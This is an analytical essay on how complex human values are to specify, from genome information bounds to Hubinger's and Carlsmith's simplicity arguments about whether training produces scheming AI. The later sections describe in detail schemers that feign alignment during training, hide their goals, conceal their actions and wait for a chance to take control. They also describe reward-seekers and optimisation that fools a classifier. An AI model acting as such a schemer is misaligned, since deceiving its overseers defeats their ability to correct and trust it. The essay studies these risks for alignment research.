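Fragility concerns how much worse outcomes get when part of a specification is missing, so it could hold for a short specification and fail for a long one. In Arbital's example, an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that specify human values may achieve none of the possible value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the happy life. LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A future with every human value except novelty might consist of people repeating one ideal experience forever.

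Some codes are less brittle than phone numbers. A page of English with one letter in twenty missing is still easy to read, because the remaining letters largely determine the missing ones. A minimum-length description has no such redundancy, but engineers would have no reason to store an AI's goal in that form. It also matters which part of the goal is missing. Most people would see no value in a future without consciousness, but a future lacking only good reputation from Frankena's list might be quite pleasant.

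How an AI responds to the gap also matters. Fifty missing bytes leave $2^{400}$ ways to complete the specification. An AI that picked one and pursued it with great power would probably do something terrible, but an AI that knew its specification was incomplete could avoid irreversible actions and ask for guidance. Arbital's entry calls for error-recovery mechanisms for this reason. It also warns that the examples an AI learns from may contain nothing that distinguishes one completion from another.

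### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the sequence fits into six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can simply contain the whole sequence. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections, and listing them at one bit each would take more than 16,000 times as much space. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* describes the mismatch between the genome's small capacity and the abilities animals have at birth as a paradox that has stumped scientists for decades. Any inborn part of human values also has to fit in the genome.

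Perhaps only some of the DNA carries meaningful information, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much. Mammals miscopy about one base in 100 million per generation. In the long run, selection has to remove harmful errors as fast as copying introduces them, and removing one error requires on average one death or one failure to reproduce. A population that loses half of its offspring in each generation has one bit of selection, so it can protect about 100 million meaningful bases, which hold 200 million bits or 25 megabytes.

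Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, and the results didn't match his calculation. The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population can support scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If this held generally, the whole genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation. A later summary on LessWrong Wiki says some limit of this kind is probable, but that simulations failed to confirm the mathematics.

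Researchers also disagree about how fast selection can add information. R. P. Worden argued in 1995 that the genetic information behind a trait grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation. David MacKay answered in 1999 that a sexually reproducing population could gain around $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome. Worden objects that MacKay's model is hopelessly unrealistic because it has every gene contribute to fitness independently.

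The two views give very different limits on how much information could be distinctively human. Roughly 300,000 generations separate us from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, selection has added at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes, to cover all our new traits, including values. With a G of 100 million, MacKay's formula allows 10,000 bits per generation, or three billion in total, which is too many to be a practical limit.

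Even a correct limit on selection would not limit K. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this difficulty in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, imagining a programmer whose code consists largely of random bits and who can fix only a limited number of them. The finished program also depends on the remaining random bits, so the programmer's choices alone may not be enough to reconstruct it. Human values may likewise contain features that selection never chose, and a full specification would have to include them.

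### From genes to drives, and from drives to values

Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and a smaller part concerns motivation. Yudkowsky roughly guessed that 90% of the DNA is junk and that a tenth of the remainder wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, begins life producing useless output and learns from experience. In his account, the genome directly specifies how the rest works, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the motivational part is there. When someone is underfed, for example, these regions produce a feeling of hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, lower fertility and dull pain.

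Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. At 1.5 bits per character, 3,000 lines of 40 characters would come to about 180,000 bits. This isn't a strict bound, because pseudocode may contain a phrase like "about to starve" without defining it, and the brainstem would need lines of its own. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone also suggested that evolution built a lot of complexity into the signals that train the brain, and compared them to "a lot of Python code".

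A complete list of innate drives would still not be a list of values. Byrnes distinguishes an innate drive from an explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, which arises when innate drives interact with what a person has learned. The genome can't refer directly to debt or popularity, because each brain has to learn those concepts and the genome doesn't encode which neurons will store them. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) addresses how inborn reactions could nonetheless lead to compassion or a sense of justice, a problem he calls tricky for this reason.

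Upbringing and culture supply the information in human values that genes don't. Suppose a child hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years, or 146 million words in total. At six characters per word, including the space, and about 1.5 bits per character, that is about 1.3 billion bits, a fifth of the size of the genome. Most of those words have nothing to do with values, so the figure is a generous upper bound on what language contributes. It doesn't include what people learn from what they see and from how others treat them.

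A strict bound on the complexity of someone's values, V, requires a program that outputs them. It could contain the person's genome, a description of the fertilised egg, a record of everything the person experienced, the laws of physics, and a procedure that reads V off the simulated adult. Up to a constant,

$$K(V) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{egg}) + K(\text{experience}) + K(\text{physics}) + K(\text{readout})$$

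The genome limits only the first term. The record of experience could be much larger, and nobody knows how to write the readout, since behaviour alone fits many combinations of wants and errors. The various numbers therefore limit different things:

| Figure | Bits | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Frankena's list | 900 | One description, for a reader of English |
| The 1,000-byte specification | 8,000 | Nothing (illustration) |
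| A few thousand lines for the hypothalamus | about 180,000 | One imagined description with undefined terms |
| One bit per generation since the split from chimpanzees | 300,000 | Information added by selection, if the disputed rate is right |
| DNA that wires the brain | 60 million | Nothing firm (guess) |
| Yudkowsky's meaningful DNA | 200 million | Nothing (simulations contradicted it) |
| Whole genome | 6 billion | K of the DNA sequence |

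None of these is a lower bound, and none of them strictly bounds K of human values from above.

### Goals that people wrote and researchers turned into programs

Some human goals can be written down in full. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent scorable single-player games. They collected 98 games, many of which involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, and translated each by hand into a program in a small formal language. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score, so it is a goal in the form that Kolmogorov complexity requires.

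The researchers then counted the distinct structures in the programs, treating "hold a ball" and "hold a block" as the same structure. They found 126, of which the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences and 63 appeared only once. Because people reused structures so much, the games are somewhat compressible. Based on the published shares, an efficient code would need at most 5.6 bits on average to name a structure, compared with 7 if all were equally common.

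Structures that appeared only once made up 12% of all occurrences. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives the next structure used about a 12% chance of being new. Ninety-eight games about one room were not enough to exhaust the vocabulary, which fits the view that human goals have many independent parts. This evidence is only suggestive, because new combinations of a few basic operations can also look like new vocabulary.

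Davidson and colleagues also trained a program to judge how human-like a game is from 89 features, and used it to search for new games. They asked 100 people to rate real and generated games on seven measures, which gave 892 evaluations. Ratings of generated games did not differ significantly from those of real games when some participant had also invented a game of the same type. Raters found the other generated games harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than real games. So a fairly small set of numbers captured a good part of what makes a game seem human, although the researchers had put a lot of knowledge about objects into the features.

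Each game's program is short partly because the formal language has terms for "holds", "in" and "on", and the simulator supplies the room. The program's length is therefore an upper bound on the game's description length only in that language and with the simulator given. Inventing a game is also very different from deciding what matters in life. A follow-up paper, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to goals that people created in a physics game.

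### Programs that define values without listing them

The phrase "the 10,000th prime number" specifies a number without giving its digits. A program could similarly specify human values by pointing to a process that produces them.

Arbital's entry describes an extreme version, a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states that re-runs evolution, goes through a hundred billion intelligent species and picks out one that ended up similar to humanity. With two symbols, its instruction table would have 200 entries of fewer than nine bits each, so if the machine worked, K of human values would be at most about 1,800 bits plus a constant. The machine would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard vast numbers of simulated beings who might be conscious.

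Kolmogorov complexity does not account for either of these drawbacks. Arbital's version of the thesis therefore covers only direct specifications of the goal that AI developers could acceptably use, and this machine would not refute it. LessWrong Wiki's version says, without that restriction, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a short program of this kind would prove it wrong.

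The length of such a program depends on how many bits it takes to pick out humanity. Naming one species among a hundred billion takes 37 bits. If the program simulates only our own universe, naming our planet takes only about 200 bits, because the observable universe has room for about $3 \times 10^{59}$ volumes the size of the Earth. But if physics involves chance, the program must also identify our history among all the possible ones, and recording every chance event since the Big Bang would take far more bits than the genome contains.

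The program could instead accept any species whose values are close enough to ours. If one intelligent species in $2^b$ qualifies, an index of about b bits is enough to find one, but nobody knows b. If b is about 20, human values are a fairly common product of evolution and have a short definition. If b is 10,000, a definition that re-runs evolution is longer than a direct specification of 8,000 bits. Changing the index gives the values of other species, so a simplicity prior would give similar weight to the values of a great many alien civilisations.

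A program could also point at people and define the goal as what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories of this type, which philosophers call ideal preference theories. In the same year, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano formally proposed an approach he called indirect normativity. Recorded data about a person define a mathematical model of that person. The definition places this model in an imagined setting with practically unlimited time and computing power, and the AI's goal is whatever the model finally writes down. The AI doesn't need to carry out this calculation and can act on its best guess about the result, much as someone can bet on a digit of pi that nobody has computed.

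The difficulty is then in the pointer, because the data have to single out the person's thinking from every other process that would produce the same recordings. The result may also depend on which person is chosen, how long they deliberate and what happens to them meanwhile. According to Arbital's entry, nobody knows a simple rule that turns observations of people into their true values.

### Claims that human values are simple

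Muehlhauser and Helm test moral theories by imagining an all-powerful genie that enforces a theory literally throughout the universe. Under hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake, the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone, and if told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

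The thought experiment is good evidence that most people want more than pleasure, but weaker evidence against hedonism as an ethical theory, because a committed hedonist can accept the universe of tiny minds and attribute the dislike of it to habit. Hedonism also may not be simple. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscientists who think that pleasure is a "gloss" that particular brain regions add to sensations. Defining pleasure that way requires describing a brain. Counting any reward signal as pleasure gives a short definition, but it implies that trivial learning programs feel pleasure.

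The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber traces human values to a drive to compress sensory information. On his theory, a pattern is interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly. This explains curiosity well, and perhaps music and jokes, but it works less well as a complete goal. A machine could generate long streams of digits that look random, then reveal the short key behind each one, making a huge gain in compression every time. The rule gives no weight to whether anyone is suffering. Arbital's entry cites the theory as a warning to people who hope to reduce all value to one principle.

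Empowerment, another short rule, measures in bits how much an agent can influence its own future. In a predictable world, someone who can bring about 1,024 different situations within a fixed time has ten bits of empowerment. An AI that tried to maximise people's empowerment would have a reason to keep them alive, healthy and free whatever they valued, so some researchers suggest it as a stand-in for human values. The formula is short, but the AI would also need to know who counts as a person, which situations count as different, and how far ahead to look. People also give up options for things they want, as when they marry or keep a promise. The proposal is better as advice about what an AI should aim for than as a claim about K, because it leaves people to supply the content of their values.

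Complex values can lead to simple outcomes. Wei Dai illustrates this with an imaginary being that has every value of an ordinary human and one much stronger wish, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. While the wish is out of reach, the being behaves much like anyone else. If it passed its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very uniform, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

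Simple values can also have elaborate results. An AI that wanted only paperclips would probably build mines, factories and spacecraft to get them, and LessWrong Wiki points out that the desire to survive leads to countless human actions and subgoals. The variety of human life is therefore poor evidence that human values are complex. Even a complete and accurate copy of human values would not guarantee a varied future, since one of those values might outweigh all the others once an AI could satisfy it with few resources.

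## Arguments about AI systems that already understand human concepts

An estimate such as 8,000 bits for human values assumes a machine that starts with no information, but a highly capable AI would already have a detailed model of people, including what they value. Whatever its own goal, it would need that model to work for people, negotiate with them or deceive them. The relevant length is then the goal's conditional complexity given the AI's world model, meaning the number of extra bits needed to specify the goal once that model is available.

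Let W be the world model and g the goal. If the machine receives W in the form of its shortest program, then up to a constant

$$K(W, g) = K(W) + K(g \mid W)$$

Two systems with the same world model and different goals, g and h, therefore have weights in the ratio $2^{K(h \mid W) - K(g \mid W)}$, up to a constant factor. K(W) may be billions of bits, but it cancels out of the ratio. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, uses this conditional complexity because aligned and deceptive systems both need a good world model to do well in training.

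Hubinger uses a simplified picture in which an AI consists of a world model, a planner that works out which actions lead to which outcomes, and an objective that ranks the outcomes. Carlsmith calls the objective's place the "goal slot". Changing its contents makes the same planner pursue something else. The slot can hold a pointer to a concept in the world model, so it doesn't need its own description of the concept. On this picture, an AI that understands what people want needs few extra bits to aim at that, but the same is true of almost anything else it understands.

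### Why a bias towards simplicity might produce schemers

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) is the written version of the talk in which Hubinger counted Christs, Luthers and Pascals. He also compares the three designs by length. He assumes that the developers confront the system with every difficult case they can devise, until it behaves perfectly throughout training. All three designs then understand what the developers want and act accordingly, so they score equally well. Which design training produces therefore depends on any bias in the training method, and Hubinger considers a bias towards short algorithms and one towards fast algorithms.

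If the world model and the planner are the same in all three designs, only the objective differs in length. A system with the intended goal built in needs a full statement of that goal. A system that points to the goal needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every case, which can take more bits than one might expect. Hubinger compares such a system to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. The duckling's rule is short, but it fails if the first thing it sees is a human, and correcting the rule takes more information. An AI that aims at "whatever this person says" has the same problem when the person makes a mistake. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or stamps as possible, so its objective can be very short. Its advantage in description length grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

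Hubinger concluded that training would by default lead to deceptive systems. In the comments he put the chance at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, and at about 70% for language models like GPT, but he asked people not to take the numbers too seriously. He left open how big the schemer's advantage is. He thought a modest countermeasure might be enough if it is ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, but developers might have to reshape how they train if it is 10,000 bits.

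He compares the designs using only the simplest member of each group, which he considers a good approximation under a simplicity prior. But the picture goals showed that a group can have far more total weight than its simplest member. Here the approximation probably understates the argument for schemers, because many long-term goals besides the simplest one would also lead to scheming.

The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the intended goal being complicated. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next token, and Hubinger and colleagues think this goal can be described about as briefly as the simplest long-term goals, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in modelling the world. Next-token prediction also doesn't directly reward planning far ahead. For both reasons, they expect less scheming from this stage of training than from later stages in which developers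 reward the model for pleasing people. They think "satisfy human preferences" would take a long description even for a system with a perfect world model, because the system would still need a rule for getting from facts about the world to what people prefer.

A system that aims to make its prediction error small must also represent which data it is predicting, for example whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and how to extend this to unusual situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this the system's "camera". A schemer that wants paperclips needs a camera too, because it must be able to tell how many paperclips any possible world contains. Hubinger and colleagues expect the likelihood of scheming in models trained to predict to depend mostly on whether the predictor's or the schemer's camera is simpler, and they suggest collecting training data in as straightforward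 a way as possible.

Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next token should be a much simpler goal than getting as much reward as possible. He also points out that the intended goal need not resemble human values. For example, developers may train a system just to collect gold coins within a fixed time, and a schemer's goal could then be only slightly shorter to describe.

### What a concept costs, and what a pointer costs

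Before estimating the schemer's advantage, Carlsmith separates two meanings of "simple". The first, which he often uses, is the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm. The second, re-writing simplicity, is the length of the algorithm when written in an ordinary programming language such as Python. An algorithm can be simple in one sense but not in the other. For example, a loop that repeats a step a thousand times takes two lines of Python, but a network that passes its input through each layer once needs separate layers for every repetition. Hubinger's argument is mostly about the length of code.

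Carlsmith first puts a limit on the cost of representing a human concept at all. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts about as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average cost per concept is then at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6 \text{ parameters}$$

If the simplest scheming goal took a single parameter, leaving out honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith considers this estimate quite conservative. A large dictionary has about 500,000 words, and with that many concepts, each would take 20,000 parameters on average. The calculation is still rough, because honesty may take more parameters than the average concept and a network can use the same parameters for many concepts.

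A schemer has to know what the developers mean by honesty in order to pass as honest. A simpler goal therefore saves it at most the difference in length between a pointer to honesty and a pointer to that goal, and Carlsmith asks why pointers should differ in length at all. Wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than pleasure, but "go for that" is the same instruction in both cases.

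Pointers would differ in length if the network kept its concepts in something like a numbered list, with the simple ones first, because a low number has fewer digits. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented positions. The table adds the length of each position in binary.

| What the pointer refers to | Position in the list | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 15 | 4 |
| The simplest scheming goals | 1 to 100 | at most 7 |
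| The goal the developers specified | 12,634 | 14 |
| Reward | 35,364 | 16 |
| Wabi-sabi | 125,355 | 17 |

With these numbers, a scheming goal is at least seven bits shorter than the specified goal. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, because it doesn't require a schemer to be ignorant of anything. But he doesn't want to rely on the image of a list, and nobody has shown that concepts that are easy to represent are also easy to turn into goals.

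To see how big the difference could get, he supposes that the world model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address. If the intended goal has an address of average length and each bit uses one parameter, pointing to it takes at most 50 extra parameters, one twenty-billionth of the network. Giving one favoured concept a shorter address barely lengthens the others. If that concept gets the address 0, every other concept can have a 1 followed by its old address, for a total of 51 bits.

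### Whether fifty bits matter

A goal that is 50 bits shorter than another can have a negligible or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how training rewards simplicity. If a shorter goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, 50 out of a trillion can hardly matter, and almost any difference in performance would outweigh them. If training picks systems with a probability proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, as a simplicity prior does, then 50 bits make the shorter goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Hubinger seems to have the exponential rule in mind, since he treats a gap of 10 bits as manageable and a gap of 10,000 as a very large problem, but Carlsmith does not take that rule for granted.

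The estimates therefore don't refute the simplicity argument, but they show that it depends on an exponential penalty on length that still applies at the scale of a few dozen bits. A change of encoding can reverse differences of this size.

### What a schemer needs besides a simple goal

Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, doubted that a schemer differs from an aligned system only in its objective. A schemer that wants paperclips has to reason that, for now, it should do what training rewards, so its planner needs some way to refer to what training rewards. If this reference takes t bits and the long-term goal takes g bits, the schemer needs g + t bits, while an aligned system needs only t because it can use the reference as its goal. On this count, the schemer always has the longer description, however simple its goal.

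Hubinger's account avoids this result because his schemer doesn't store the reference. It works out at runtime that it should please the developers and what would please them, so it uses thinking time instead of bits. But a system with the goal "find out what training rewards and do that" could work out the details the same way, and its goal sounds about as short as "make paperclips".

Such a system might not be aligned either, because it might care about the reward rather than what the developers meant by it. Carlsmith treats these reward-seekers as a separate type. Unlike schemers, they care only about the current episode, the stretch of time whose results can affect how training changes the system. If reward-seekers are as simple as schemers, simplicity favours misaligned systems but not scheming in particular.

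Kirk also questioned whether a long-term goal adds as little complexity as Hubinger assumed, because the system must be able to represent the long term and plan that far ahead. Alignment might be easier to reach early in training, when the system can't yet do either. Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a language model has to predict people, who plan far ahead. It would therefore probably have the machinery for long-term planning, which later training could direct toward the model's own goals.

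A schemer also has to do extra reasoning to decide to scheme, check whether it is time to stop pretending, and cover up anything it does in the meantime. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower, but he expects developers to avoid training methods that strongly favour speed, since he thinks such methods produce systems that cope badly with new cases. Carlsmith adds in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the extra reasoning may also need its own parameters. If it needs more than 50, it cancels the saving from the shorter pointer.

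His best guess is that non-schemers have the advantage when finished systems are compared directly, because schemers must do this extra reasoning. He thinks schemers are most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable long-term goal early and the system then behaves well to serve that goal, so that training does not select against it. This worry depends on the order in which training builds a system, so a low estimate of a pointer's length does little to reduce it.

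The goal slot may not exist. Belrose and Pope quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a planner able to take any goal is inefficient, because it has to learn and store information that is useless for its present goal and can't take the shortcuts that a specialised system could. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. This is a good reason to doubt a perfectly clean slot. It's less persuasive against a rough one, because people use the same language model for many tasks, so developers evidently find some of that flexibility worth the inefficiency. Carlsmith also doubts that the toy picture fits well, and he thinks a messier kind of goal-directedness would probably make a schemer's extra reasoning a greater disadvantage.

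### The hydrogen prediction

Carlsmith points out that if training produces schemers because it strongly favours simple goals, and the order in which a system acquires its parts makes no difference, we should expect a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal, perhaps the simplest possible. That goal need not have anything to do with training. If "maximise hydrogen" is the shortest goal for a system with a detailed world model, an AI that spent its training collecting gold coins should end up with that goal.

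Carlsmith is sceptical of this, partly because he suspects that the order does matter. Most stories about schemers give them a goal closer to their training, such as getting gold things forever. One could defend the simplicity argument by saying that concepts that matter in training become easier to point to, so gold gets a shorter address than hydrogen. But the developers' specified goal and the reward also matter in training, so their addresses would get shorter too, and the schemer's goal would lose some or all of its simplicity advantage.

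Constant pressure towards simplicity would also undermine the schemer's plan, which is to behave well in training so that its goal survives. If training keeps shortening goals however well the system behaves, an AI that wants gold forever will end up with a simpler goal, such as wanting hydrogen, so it has less reason to play along. Hubinger replied to Carlsmith that the AI has some chance of being the design that training favours, and should therefore play along. Carlsmith doesn't see why an AI that can tell its goal isn't the simplest one would believe this.

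### Simplicity as likelihood, and goals as summaries

Belrose and Pope think the simplicity argument fails even without considering pointers. "Simple" can reasonably mean "having a short description", and an efficient language gives short descriptions to likely things. "Training favours simple goals" then means only that likely goals are likely, and the fact that paperclips or hydrogen seem simple to people is no evidence about what training produces. Carlsmith similarly warns against defining "simple" as "probable". The number of parameters might be an independent measure of simplicity, but nobody has yet used it to compare a schemer's goal with an aligned one.

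Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, simplicity should favour networks that memorise their examples, because such a network could follow the very simple rule of giving the same answer to every new question. Carlsmith replies that fitting the examples and then switching to something completely different doesn't look simple at all. His reply seems right, but a schemer also switches to different behaviour once it sees its chance, so a defender of the simplicity argument has to say that the schemer's goal stays the same and only its circumstances change.

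This defence requires goals to be real parts of the system, which Belrose and Pope deny. On the view they call goal reductionism, an AI learns many habits, each active in certain situations, and "goal" is a label that people apply when the habits form a compact pattern. Giving weights to goals would then be a mistake, because having a short summary of a behaviour doesn't make it easier to learn.

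Belrose and Pope illustrate this view with an old puzzle about frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because frogs of either kind catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that frogs have no such precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that snap at the right things in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce AI systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is reassuring as long as those situations resemble the ones in training. But the worry about scheming concerns an unusual situation, in which the AI has a real opportunity to take control, and developers can't easily stage that convincingly.

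Even an explicit objective inside a system might matter less than one would think. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that gets N plans for an operation from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. They argue that no value of N would lead the program to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all operations. A very large N would instead turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room without ever operating.

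The example shows that an objective inside a system doesn't have to control everything the system does. But the hospital program only chooses from a list of suggestions. Belrose and Pope concede that real systems would search differently, though they expect the core of the process to be similar.

Carlsmith answers with an example of human planning. Someone who buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there has in mind both the aim and how the ticket helps. An AI that plans like this has a goal in a fuller sense than reductionism seems to allow. He grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems' goals were only loose descriptions of their habits. Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising spontaneously seems overconfident, because their case against goals is weakest for the systems that plan most like people.

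### Knowing human values and having them

Language models have turned this argument into a dispute about actual systems. In 2023 Matthew Barnett used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to challenge researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes three things that an AI project might achieve: an AI that understands human values, a function developers can consult that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would, and an AI that cares about the function's ratings.

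Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted that a very intelligent AI would understand people, but he argues that MIRI did expect it to be hard to get a function that judges outcomes as people would. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because the instruction left out everything else Mickey cared about. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome is good. Barnett concludes that the function is nearly within reach, and that MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it once did.

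In terms of description length, his claim is that a very short program can now specify something close to human values. The program runs a language model and prompts it to rate how good an outcome is. If M is the model and V′ is the set of ratings it gives, then $K(V' \mid M)$ is no more than the length of that program, which might be a few hundred bits. This doesn't make human values simple to specify without M. A model with a trillion parameters has more than 150 times as many parameters as the human genome has bits, so it has plenty of room for a long specification.

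Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 has he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, a process he considers unreliable even for a one-bit goal. In his view, an AI could have a complete account of human values in its world model without having any of them as its own goals.

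One critic of Barnett's short program observed that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and that it doesn't solve any part of alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model inside the AI could share its whole train of thought. They have a point, since a rating available at every step of planning is much more useful than an occasional phone call. But the system still has to act on the rating, and a program that made it act against the rating would be just as short.

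Another commenter reframed the dispute in terms of conditional complexity. A capable model that learns from very varied data will be able to represent nearly anything that appears on the web, so what matters is which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to point to. On this view, GPT-4's grasp of ethics suggests that human values are fairly simple to point to, but not that they are simpler than other goals, because a model that learns about human values from the web also learns about paperclips and hydrogen there.

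Some participants questioned the distinction between predicting human preferences and having them. One asked what evidence could show that a language model only predicts, and suggested that if developers can reliably change how a model behaves, they might be changing what it wants. Another answered that the model only produces probabilities for the next token, and that programmers decide what to do with them. A third agreed that current models care about people's preferences, but said the difficulty is getting more powerful systems to care robustly, with no other aims mixed in and under far more optimisation. He said he would change his mind somewhat if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without separate filters.

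Barnett's function would also have to hold up under heavy optimisation. The hospital program suggests how it might fail: a search for the outcome with the highest rating will tend to find outcomes that the rater misjudges. Barnett considers an average person's judgment an adequate standard, because Yudkowsky asked for no more than that in his essays. Yudkowsky doesn't want a language model's picture of human moral talk to run the galaxy, however good the picture is. He would rather give an AI limited aims, such as having little impact on the world, and he thinks those are missing from the training data because people don't have them. Someone objected that people do write about such aims, so a language model has concepts of them to point to.

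Barnett's evidence may matter most for the order in which a system learns things. In Hubinger's account, an AI early in training has crude stand-ins for the intended goal, such as an error-prone gold-coin detector. If the AI already understands what the developers want, training can improve its performance by replacing the stand-in with a pointer to that understanding. Language models learn a great deal about people from text before developers train them to pursue anything, and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not predicted such language ability so early. But training could also improve performance by making the stand-in a long-term goal, once the AI knows that it is in training and can see why it should play along. An AI needs to know how training works to scheme in this way, and language models learn that from the same text.

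## Experiments on which functions and goals neural networks favour

A model that understands people can point to good and bad goals with almost equally short descriptions, so a lot depends on which goals training tends to produce. Researchers can measure which results training favours by repeating it and counting the outcomes. They have mostly done this with small networks and simple tasks, where they can repeat training thousands or billions of times.

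### Setting the parameters at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, treated a network much like a machine that reads a random tape. The tape is the network's list of parameters, and the output is the function the network computes with them. They call the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function, so random settings can produce some functions far more often than others.

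Their test network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a single output that was also 0 or 1, which makes about 2,000 parameters. Seven inputs can take 128 combinations, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such strings, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network can compute almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random settings would have less than one chance in a billion billion of giving the same function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion settings, and the r-th most common function turned up with a probability of about

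$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

The most common function therefore appears about once in 90 tries. Drawing the parameters from a bell curve instead of a uniform range made very little difference.

To test whether the common functions were simple, the researchers used a measure of complexity they could calculate, taken from earlier work on other systems such as the folding of RNA molecules. It is based on the Lempel-Ziv method, which cuts a string into chunks and starts a new chunk when the next bits no longer repeat something that came before. The measure is the average number of chunks from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A string of 128 answers that averages 12 chunks has a complexity of 12 × 7 = 84, while a string of 128 zeros gets the minimum of 7.

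All functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and with two measures of how easily its output flips when an input changes. These measures agreed with one another only roughly.

The probabilities stayed under a ceiling of the kind that algorithmic information theory predicts:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

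Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The reasoning is close to that of the coding theorem. Someone who knows the map from parameters to functions can specify a function by its place in the distribution, using about $\log_2 (1/P(f))$ bits. If the map has a short description, a likely function must have one too. The map's description is short because it amounts to "read the parameters, put them into the layers, and run the network on every input". The bound also requires that many parameter settings give the same function, and that the map rarely produces strings like the digits of pi, which are simple but compress poorly.

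Carlsmith suspected that this kind of bound holds for any distribution over parameters. He mentions that Chris Mingard, who has worked on these experiments, considers the bound non-trivial, but Carlsmith says he doesn't yet understand why. Part of the reason is that the map must be simple. If the map were very complicated, b would be so large that the bound would exclude nothing. But Carlsmith's suspicion is partly right, because the bound would also hold for a network that gave all $2^{128}$ functions the same probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory only describes the form a bias would take and doesn't prove that one exists, so the evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

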